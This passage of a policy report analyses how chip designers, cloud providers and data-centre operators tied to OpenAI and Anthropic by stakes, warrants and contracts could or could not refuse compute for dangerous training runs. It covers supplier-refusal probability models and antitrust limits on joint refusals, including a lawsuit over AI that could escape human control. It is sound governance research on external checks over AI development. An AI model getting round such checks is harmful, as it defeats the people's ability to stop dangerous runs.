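A lab that leases its own chips, as Anthropic has begun to do, depends less on cloud providers but still depends on chip designers. Nvidia, the largest of these, has also become a major investor in its customers. In October 2026 its shares in other companies were worth $109.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains*. Of that, $65.5 billion was in private companies, almost three times the January figure, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026).

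### Nvidia's investments

Nvidia's largest known investment in a lab is in OpenAI. In September 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, in shares that gave it no control, while OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. One gigawatt would power roughly 750,000 American homes. The first $10 billion depended on a final agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia's systems, according to Daily Maverick's *Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI as AI datacenter competition intensifies* (2025).

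Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became binding. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'*). Later that month, the companies replaced it with a simpler $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares (eWeek, 2026, *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*). Siegler (2026) estimates in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that the purchase gave Nvidia about 4 per cent of OpenAI, and that Nvidia also held 2.6 per cent of Anthropic.

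In August 2026 Nvidia took on a different kind of risk for OpenAI by guaranteeing a minimum value for a huge data-centre site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is leasing the site for 20 years from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier there. If OpenAI defaults and SB Energy cannot recover the minimum by finding another tenant or selling the site, Nvidia must pay the difference, up to $105 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026).

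Nvidia also invests in the cloud companies that rent out its chips. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* lists CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, and Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?* adds Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe. A lab that moves from one of these companies to another still rents Nvidia chips from a company Nvidia has invested in.

Nvidia is going beyond minority stakes by agreeing to buy all of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open-source AI models, for about $13 billion. Infobae expects the purchase to close in 2027. A developer who makes a model's weights public gives up control of its use. Nvidia would own a major channel for distributing such models as well as designing the chips that run many of them. Nvidia could remove a dangerous model from the platform, but not the copies people had already downloaded. It also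 has a commercial reason to keep models available, because people need chips to run them.

### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 AMD, a rival chip designer, issued OpenAI a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI earns the shares in stages by buying AMD's chips. It earns the first batch after one gigawatt of chips is delivered, and must buy six gigawatts to earn them all. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD calls the warrant a "material inducement" to sign the supply contract, while OpenAI says the warrant is meant "to further align strategic interests".

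The warrant rewards OpenAI for expanding its compute, much as Google's conditional funding rewards Anthropic for growth. It also gives AMD some power over OpenAI. If AMD ends the supply contract early "for cause", OpenAI loses every share it has not yet earned or cannot yet buy. Losing them would hurt OpenAI, but "cause" in a supply contract usually means something like failure to pay, so AMD could use the clause against a dangerous project only if the contract treated such a project as a breach.

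OpenAI could also gain influence over AMD. The warrant mentions voting rights, so OpenAI might one day help choose its supplier's directors, unless other terms limit its vote. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* reports that Meta has a similar warrant and that the chip start-up Cerebras has issued warrants to OpenAI.

AMD has taken the more usual position of investor with Anthropic. According to AMD, it promised in July 2026 to invest up to $5 billion in the lab, which plans to install up to two gigawatts of AMD chips.

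### How a chipmaker could refuse

A chipmaker's power comes from deciding who gets its chips when there are not enough for everyone. NVIDIA (2025) said its chips for cloud computing were "sold out", and a year later it was still selling every AI chip it could make. It could put a lab's order at the back of the queue, or decline to supply any cloud company that planned to host the lab. The second option would affect the lab at every cloud company it approached for NVIDIA chips, while a single cloud provider can withhold only its own services.

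It would also act slowly, because it would not affect chips already delivered. Nvidia could limit the training runs a lab attempts in two years but not the one it starts this week. Nvidia also knows less than a cloud provider about how a lab uses its chips, because it sees the orders but not the power consumption or network traffic.

Nvidia could easily survive the loss of one lab. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026, excluding data-centre chip sales to China. As long as the shortage lasts, it could sell any chips it withheld from OpenAI to another buyer. If Nvidia had no other ties to OpenAI, refusing to supply it would cost Nvidia very little in the short run.

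The investments make a refusal expensive for Nvidia, when it would otherwise cost almost nothing. Siegler values OpenAI at about $850 billion, which makes a 4 per cent stake worth $34 billion. If a refusal cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, Nvidia would lose $3.4 billion on its shares. If the refusal also made a default in Ohio 5 percentage points more likely once the leases had begun, and Nvidia had to pay the full $105 billion in a default, its expected loss would rise by $5.25 billion, to a total of about $8.7 billion.

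The guarantee also gives Nvidia the right to take over the lease if OpenAI defaults, Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. A missed payment triggers that right, so it would not help Nvidia restrain a lab whose dangerous model earned enough to pay the rent.

If the shortage ended, the risk of lost sales would become the greater obstacle. Cyprus Mail reports that Nvidia could earn $600 billion by 2030 from supplying OpenAI with 16 gigawatts of computing power. If Nvidia refused to supply OpenAI, much of that business might move to AMD permanently.

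Nvidia may invest more cautiously now. Huang resigned in November 2026, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, has promised to assess new investments and guarantees "rigorously". But the existing commitments remain, and those in Ohio could last 20 years from the start of each lease.

### Five suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic both buy compute from several companies. Whether a lab with many suppliers faces more scrutiny than a lab with one depends on how many of the suppliers have to agree.

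Suppose a lab has five possible suppliers, and each would refuse a dangerous training run with a probability of 0.8. Suppose also that they decide independently, and that any one of them could host the run alone. The run then stops only if all five refuse:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33*

Now suppose that a rule requires all five to consent. The run goes ahead only if nobody refuses, and each supplier fails to refuse with a probability of 0.2:

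*1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.9997*

| Number of suppliers | Chance of stopping the run if one willing supplier is enough | Chance if all must consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

Adding four equally careful suppliers therefore cuts the chance of stopping a dangerous run from 80 per cent to 33 per cent, unless all five must consent to the run. More suppliers make the lab less dependent on any one of them, but they strengthen the check only if such a requirement exists, and the published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts contain none.

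Requiring joint consent would block some harmless runs, because suppliers make mistakes. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to giving many parties a veto. For example, if each of five suppliers independently refused a harmless run 5 per cent of the time, a rule that all five must consent would block about 23 per cent of harmless runs.

A majority rule does much better on these assumptions. If stopping a run takes three refusals out of five, the suppliers stop 94 per cent of dangerous runs and only about 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. However, all five would have to examine every large run, including runs in other companies' data centres. Somebody would also have to count the votes and enforce the result, which would suit a regulator better than a group of competing companies.

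### When suppliers are not independent or interchangeable

In practice, AI labs' suppliers share financial interests. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers and business partners agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of its non-voting shares at its listing, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion and AMD committed $2.5 billion, while Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC committed smaller amounts. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, may soon own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, because its board has also approved investing up to $500 million in OpenAI.

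Shared interests can make each supplier less likely to refuse a dangerous run. If they cut the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.5, five suppliers would stop only 3 per cent of dangerous runs when one willing supplier is enough for a run to proceed, and 97 per cent when all five must consent.

They can also lead the suppliers to make the same decision. In the extreme case, all five refuse or all five accept, so they act as one supplier and the chance of stopping the run is 0.5 under either rule. Joint consent would then lose its advantage. Joint consent works best among parties with different interests, which is a reason to include a public agency alongside several shareholders in the same lab.

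A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. If only two of the five suppliers have enough spare capacity for the run, the chance of stopping it rises from 0.33 to 0.64. This effect lasts only as long as the shortage. A lab can also free up chips it already rents by serving fewer customers for a few weeks, in which case it needs no new supplier.

A supplier that must give 90 days' notice, as SpaceX must, has no chance of stopping a 60-day training run, however dangerous it thinks the run is.

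Control over a training run also depends on where its chips are. The chips must constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together. If a very large run needs a single connected site and only one supplier has one big enough, that supplier alone decides whether the run goes ahead. But if the run needs chips from three suppliers at once, any of them can stop it, so the lab needs something close to their joint consent even though no law requires it.

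| Situation, with each supplier refusing independently at 0.8 | Chance of stopping the run |
|---|---|
| Any of the five can host it | 0.33 |
| Only two have enough spare chips | 0.64 |
| Only one has a large enough site | 0.80 |
| The run needs three suppliers at once | 0.992 |

A lab has good commercial reasons to avoid the lower rows. It wants several sites that can each handle its largest job, and software that can move between different chips. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, says that using a range of hardware lets the company match each job to the right chip. The same flexibility would help it replace a supplier that refused.

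### Suppliers that depend on one customer

A cloud company can be formally separate from a lab and still rely on it for survival. OpenAI's contract with Oracle requires payments of $60 billion a year from 2027, according to PitchBook. That is more than OpenAI's projected net revenue for 2026, which was about $53 billion as of April that year. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI to keep growing or raising money to be paid.

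This gives Oracle an interest much like a large shareholder's. If withholding compute made OpenAI 5 percentage points more likely to default before paying anything on the $300 billion contract, Oracle's expected loss would be $15 billion of revenue, less whatever it could earn by renting the capacity to others. That is close to the $17.5 billion Microsoft would lose on its shares if a refusal cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent. Siegler notes that Oracle also owns some of OpenAI, but the contract alone would create most of this incentive.

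CoreWeave is in a weaker position. PitchBook puts its contracts with OpenAI at $22.4 billion, a large sum for a specialist cloud company but only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's committed infrastructure spending. If the two companies stopped working together, CoreWeave would lose a major customer, while OpenAI would lose only one of its smaller suppliers. CoreWeave also has to consider Nvidia, which owns shares in both companies and supplies the chips CoreWeave rents out.

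The imbalance is greatest at TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses AMD's chips. In November 2026 it agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years. It then had only 35 megawatts installed and planned to reach a little over 450 by early 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). If those figures are right, nearly everything TensorWave builds will serve OpenAI, so refusing OpenAI would mean closing most of its business.

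A ban on hyperscalers owning shares in labs would leave all of this in place. It might even make such dependence more common if labs moved their work from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller companies. A diversified company with no stake in the lab would be better placed to refuse, but few such companies exist. Even SpaceX, which seems to fit that description, may soon get about half its revenue from Anthropic.

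### Labs with their own compute

OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to reduce their need for outside suppliers. OpenAI has worked with Broadcom to design its own chip, for TSMC to make. Daily Maverick describes the chip as a way to strengthen OpenAI's bargaining position with other chip suppliers. PitchBook lists $350 billion of obligations to Broadcom, more than to any other supplier. Anthropic has formed a team to design chips for Claude, according to CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO*. Both labs would still need a manufacturer, but they could do without Nvidia for part of their work.

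OpenAI is securing data centres too, through its Stargate project with Oracle and SoftBank and through leases like the one in Ohio. SoftBank owns the Ohio landlord, SB Energy, in which OpenAI and Nvidia have both invested. By Siegler's account, SoftBank has also agreed to investments that would give it about 13 per cent of OpenAI. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation for the site. The landlord, the chip supplier and the builders of the power supply would all gain from OpenAI's success.

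IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's direct leasing of chips, which the lab calls Anthropic Direct, splits the supply of compute into more pieces because the lab can contract separately for the chips and for the data centres that house them.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* describes a typical chip lease, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to a lab. If the lab stops paying, the company leases the chips to someone else or sells them to repay the debt. The chip designer may guarantee part of the chips' value, which makes lenders more willing to lend.

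Each party in such an arrangement controls something the lab needs, but few could use it to stop a dangerous job:

| Party | What it controls | When it could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | New chips | Before delivery |
| Owner of the leased chips | The right to use them | Usually when the lab misses payments |
| Owner of the building | The site | Usually when the tenant breaks the lease |
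| Data-centre operator | Power, cooling and physical access | At any time in practice, though its contract may forbid it |

Of the parties in the table, the operator is the most plausible check on the lab, because its staff can switch the machines off. But it works for the lab, which may be the building's only tenant, and it probably sees no more of the lab's work than a cloud provider would. Its position is similar to TensorWave's, but it has even less of its own capital at stake.

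In the five-supplier example, a lab with its own data centre has a sixth source of compute that is always available to it. If one willing supplier is enough, the other five cannot stop any run that fits in that data centre, however careful they are. A law requiring outside consent could still apply to such a run, but it would have to cover the lab's own machines as well as the compute it rents.

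## What competition law can and cannot reach

Under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, governments can already block a share purchase, order a company to sell shares or strike down a contract. Lawmakers wrote it to protect customers and rival companies from market power. To use it against a tie between a cloud company and an AI lab, an authority would have to show harm to competition. In Britain and the EU, it would first have to show that the tie counts as a merger.

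### Tests for a minority stake

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying shares in another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. In the closest precedent, the chemical company du Pont bought 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and sold it paint and fabric for cars. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the shareholding was unlawful because it had helped du Pont win most of General Motors' orders at the expense of other suppliers. Four years later the court ordered du Pont to sell the shares. US authorities can therefore challenge a supplier's minority stake in a customer, even decades after the purchase.

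Competition authorities may not hear in advance that a cloud company is buying a stake in an AI lab. Companies must notify them before many large acquisitions, but the duty covers shares that carry votes for directors, so Amazon and Google could generally buy non-voting shares in Anthropic without notifying them. The authorities can still investigate an unreported purchase if they find out about it.

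Section 8 of the same act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions when the competing business is small. It applies whether or not either company owns shares in the other. It could keep a Microsoft director off OpenAI's board, since both companies sell AI models. It would generally not stop a lab from sharing a director with a cloud company that had no models of its own, even if that company was the lab's main supplier.

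In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer "material influence" over another company's policy, which is much less than control. A holding above 25 per cent is usually enough, and the CMA may look at holdings of 15 per cent or less if the buyer has other sources of influence, such as a board seat or a contract the company depends on. In 2020 it found that Amazon would gain material influence over the delivery company Deliveroo with a 16 per cent stake, although it cleared the deal. To be reviewed, a deal must also involve a target company with enough sales in Britain, or two businesses that together have a large enough share of a British market.

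The EU's test is harder to meet, because the European Commission can review a deal under the merger rules only if the buyer gains lasting "decisive influence". This usually means the power to make or veto strategic decisions such as the budget or the choice of senior managers. Under the Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract combined with a shareholding can also meet the test in exceptional cases, by making one company so dependent on another that it loses control of its own strategy.

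The table applies the four tests to a lab that has signed a ten-year contract with a cloud company that also sells AI models.

| Law | The cloud company owns 15 per cent, without votes | The cloud company owns 27 per cent, with votes |
|---|---|---|
| US merger law | Applies, usually without advance notice | Applies, usually with advance notice |
| US ban on shared directors | Applies only if the companies share a director or officer | Applies only if the companies share a director or officer |
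| UK material influence | Possible, if the lab depends heavily on the contract | Likely |
| EU control | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless the lab is exceptionally dependent |

Meeting one of these thresholds only allows the authority to examine a merger. To block it, the authority must still show that the merger would harm competition.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The most detailed official account of these ties comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered the agreements and the reasons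 for them, the companies' rights over decisions such as product releases, and the topics of their regular meetings.

FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The companies had supplied documents up to September 2024, so the findings predate the looser terms between Microsoft and OpenAI and most of Anthropic's current contracts. To protect trade secrets, staff left out many details and often did not name the partnership they were describing.

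All three partnerships gave the cloud company a large financial interest in the lab. By then, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. Staff also found documents in which some of the companies recognised that the cloud company might one day buy the whole lab, though others were less keen.

Rights to influence the lab varied more. At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board and gave up the seat in 2024, but it continued to receive information through regular meetings. Consultation and advance notice could help a compute provider learn of a dangerous project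 before it started, but neither gives the provider a right to stop it.

Exclusivity could also affect when a lab released its models. Under at least one partnership, the lab could not launch a new model through its own service before the cloud company had it, nor keep a much better version for its own customers. Terms like these protect the cloud company's sales, and they also give it a commercial interest in getting every new model early, including one that the lab might prefer to test for longer with a few customers.

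The labs had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. One company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but staff found documents in which several companies appeared to treat the two as linked. One cloud company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. If investment and supply are parts of one bargain, a provider that threatened to withhold compute would put both at risk.

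In another document, one cloud company noted that its spending on data centres for the lab carried limited risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. The company was considering what would happen if the lab ran out of money, but the same would be true if the company cut the lab off.

Cloud companies also received sensitive information, including intellectual property and the lab's finances, model performance and future compute needs. Some agreements may have let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. A provider could learn much more about a lab's work from these arrangements than from power readings and billing records. But the companies agreed to share information in order to build products and chips, and the FTC staff worried that cloud companies might use it to develop competing models. A rule that stopped such sharing to protect competition could also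 leave a provider less able to recognise a dangerous job.

Staff identified three effects to watch. A cloud company might give its partner compute and withhold it from other labs, contracts and technical differences might make it hard for a lab to change providers, and the cloud company might gain information that its rivals lacked. They did not say whether anyone had broken the law, and they did not examine whether a provider would stop its partner from misusing a model.

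The commissioners disagreed about how much to conclude. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the factual findings, which she thought left "no doubt" about the three cloud companies' significant roles in shaping AI, but dissented from the part on possible effects. She suggested that future study instead examine whether agreements between cloud companies and labs might restrict free speech. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and wrote one of his own, which she joined. Both rejected the staff's warnings about competition, and Ferguson later became chairman of the FTC, the agency that would have to act on those warnings.

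### British and European reviews

The CMA examined the same three partnerships and found that it had no power to review any of them as a merger. Its reasons differed:

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
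| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but had not since moved up to control |

The CMA decided the Amazon case on Anthropic's size, so it did not have to settle whether Amazon had influence over the company. Anthropic is now much larger and would probably pass the sales threshold if Amazon made a new purchase that increased its influence.

The CMA looked at Google's shares in Anthropic and the two companies' cloud contract together. The shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic could buy compute and sell its models elsewhere.

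The Microsoft case took the longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. British law treats a move from material influence to control as a new merger, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI's commercial policy. It concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for compute. By then it was far too late to review how Microsoft had first gained influence in 2019. The CMA said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

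British merger law can apply to some deals in which nobody buys a company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and licensed its technology. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the arrangement as a merger but cleared it. If Altman and OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's offer to hire them in November 2023, the CMA might have reviewed that arrangement too, but only after they had moved.

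The European Commission said in January 2024 that it was considering whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That June Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said it could not, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The Commission could still investigate exclusive terms under the separate rules on anticompetitive agreements and dominant companies.

Inquiries into cloud computing itself have focused on how easily customers can switch providers. In July 2025 the CMA concluded a market investigation, finding that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. It recommended considering them for "strategic market status", which would let it impose special rules of conduct on them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that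 places extra duties on the largest digital companies, and gave itself about a year to complete them. By then the FTC had begun a broad investigation of Microsoft that reportedly covered its cloud and AI businesses.

ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

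### Should authorities unwind the stakes?

Commentators disagree about whether authorities should break these ties. Sharma argues for unwinding the cross-holdings, which would require cloud companies to give up their shares in labs. Barnett argues that the partnerships divide labour efficiently, because a lab specialises in research while a larger company contributes money, data centres and access to customers.

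Barnett's argument about the division of labour supports the supply contracts better than it supports the shareholdings. OpenAI did need a partner, since it was a small research organisation when Microsoft invested in 2019 and could hardly have built its own data centres. But a lab and a compute provider can divide the work by contract alone. SpaceX, for example, rents Anthropic hundreds of thousands of chips without any disclosed stake in it. Shares may still help when a lab has no cash, because it can pay partly with a claim on its future profits. That mattered a great deal for OpenAI in 2019, but it matters much less for Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public.

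Unwinding the stakes would remove the largest obstacle to refusal at Amazon but would change little at Oracle, which depends on OpenAI's payments. The authorities would also need evidence of harm to competition in each case. The du Pont precedent supports action against a minority stake, but du Pont supplied most of what its customer ordered, while Anthropic and now OpenAI divide their orders among several suppliers.

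### Harm to competition and independence of control

A competition authority worries that a cloud company with shares in one lab will be too ready to refuse compute to other labs. A shareholding that doesn't have this effect can still obstruct the division of authority over frontier AI, by making the company too reluctant to refuse compute to the lab it partly owns.

Suppose a cloud company owns 14.7 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion. Cutting off a rival lab would cost the cloud company $2 billion in profit and raise the value of its partner lab by 1 per cent, or $10 billion. The company's share of that gain is only $1.47 billion, so it keeps serving the rival, and the competition authority has little reason to object. Now suppose that refusing to run a dangerous job for its partner would cut the partner's value by 10 per cent. The cloud company would lose $14.7 billion on its shares, plus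 any lost sales. A stake too small to make cutting off a rival profitable can therefore still give the company a very strong reason not to act as a check on its partner.

A deal can also fail the competition test without making cloud providers less independent of labs. If two of five providers merged and neither had ties to a lab, customers would have less choice and prices might rise. But in the earlier example, where any one provider can host a dangerous run, reducing the number of providers from five to four raises the chance of stopping the run from 33 to 41 per cent.

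Remedies can conflict in the same way. An authority concerned about Microsoft's power over OpenAI would want OpenAI to be free to use other clouds, and the CMA counted that freedom in the partnership's favour. But that freedom also makes it easier for OpenAI to evade a refusal by Microsoft. Measures that make it cheaper for any lab to change provider have a similar effect. A law requiring every provider's consent could offset the harm to oversight, but competition authorities have no general power to impose such a requirement.

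The aims of protecting competition and dividing authority over frontier AI overlap. A full merger between a large cloud company and an independent lab would end the separation between them, and a competition authority might well block it because the cloud company could then deny competing labs compute. Competition law is therefore most useful for preventing further integration, and much less useful against existing minority stakes that leave competition intact.

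### When providers refuse together

Competition law can also make it harder for independent providers to act as gatekeepers. In the United States, a company is generally free to choose its customers, so antitrust law will rarely prevent Microsoft from deciding on its own not to host a dangerous training run. A dominant company faces more legal risk when it refuses to supply a competitor, so Google would be at greater risk if it cut off Anthropic while supplying its own lab.

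A joint refusal to supply is much riskier than a refusal by one company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without weighing any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. An agreement by competing clouds not to supply a particular lab could count as a group boycott, and courts have condemned some boycotts without weighing their benefits.

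Good intentions may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that its engineers would not discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap work that endangered the public. The court rejected this defence, holding that companies cannot justify a restraint under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Cloud companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that they were stopping one dangerous job and left competition otherwise untouched.

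The majority vote described earlier, in which three of five suppliers can stop a run, would have this legal problem. The two outvoted suppliers would be refusing a customer because they had agreed with their competitors to do so. The risk depends heavily on who makes the decision:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| One provider refuses on its own judgement | Low, unless it is dominant and gains from harming a rival |
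| Providers share technical warnings about attacks | Low, if they leave out commercial information |
| Providers vote, and all obey the result | High, unless a statute protects them |
| A regulator orders every provider to refuse | Low, because each is obeying the order |

Winning plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, and any one member of an unlawful agreement may have to pay the whole sum, which adds to the cost of refusing. If a joint refusal cost a lab $5 billion and the providers put their chance of losing in court at 10 per cent, each would face an expected liability of up to $1.5 billion. For the provider with no stake and $2 billion of profit at risk, the penalty needed to make refusal worthwhile would rise from $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

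### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit alleging that AI labs agreed to slow development shows how quickly such a claim can arise. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier models so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business (SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind expressed support. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*).

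The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not allow rivals "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely resembles the reasoning in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

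Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

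A court may well find that general statements of support fall short of an agreement, since companies can respond to the same danger in the same way without agreeing to. But the complaint shows the risk for a cloud company that refused to serve a lab, announced why and urged other providers to follow. If they did, the lab could likewise cite the announcement as evidence of an agreement.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the order would forbid joint limits on development speed, compute and training, or release dates, while leaving each company free to take its own safety measures. It would bind only the companies in the case, but Google is one of them and SpaceXAI's parent rents compute to Anthropic. The order could also discourage other compute providers from agreeing on a shared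 limit on the size of training runs.

The case is still at an early stage. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a report on 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the four companies agreed to anything unlawful.

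### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but the industry's request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Not all the companies thought they needed one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

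The Trump administration's first responses were sceptical. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller lab Cohere, similarly objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

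Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could help the leading labs. They could save money on training while continuing to sell their present models, and smaller competitors might have to accept limits that the leaders designed. The danger could still be real even if the leading labs benefit, but their possible gain is a reason to have a public body set the limits and check that they are no wider than safety requires.

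Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging about cooperation, though he too thought existing law was probably enough. He offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes how the department could issue new guidance or use its business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and officials say whether they expect to challenge it. Two former heads of the antitrust agencies, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption.

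Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, labs could probably warn each other about a weakness in a model or a new form of misuse. According to Mondaq, the policy probably does not extend to agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. If a cloud company warned its competitors that a named lab was running a suspicious job, the warning would fall between these two cases. It might help the others recognise the danger, but it could also disclose a customer's plans and lead to a joint refusal to serve the lab.

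Guidance also leaves companies open to private lawsuits. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, and its reasoning may persuade a court, but it cannot stop subscribers or a rejected lab from suing. Only Congress can create a new exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as only partial protection, because an agreement to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

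The same companies have also faced the opposite complaint. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November several non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. If the court granted the order, each company would have to stop, without needing an agreement with its competitors.

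## How earlier industries separated infrastructure from its users

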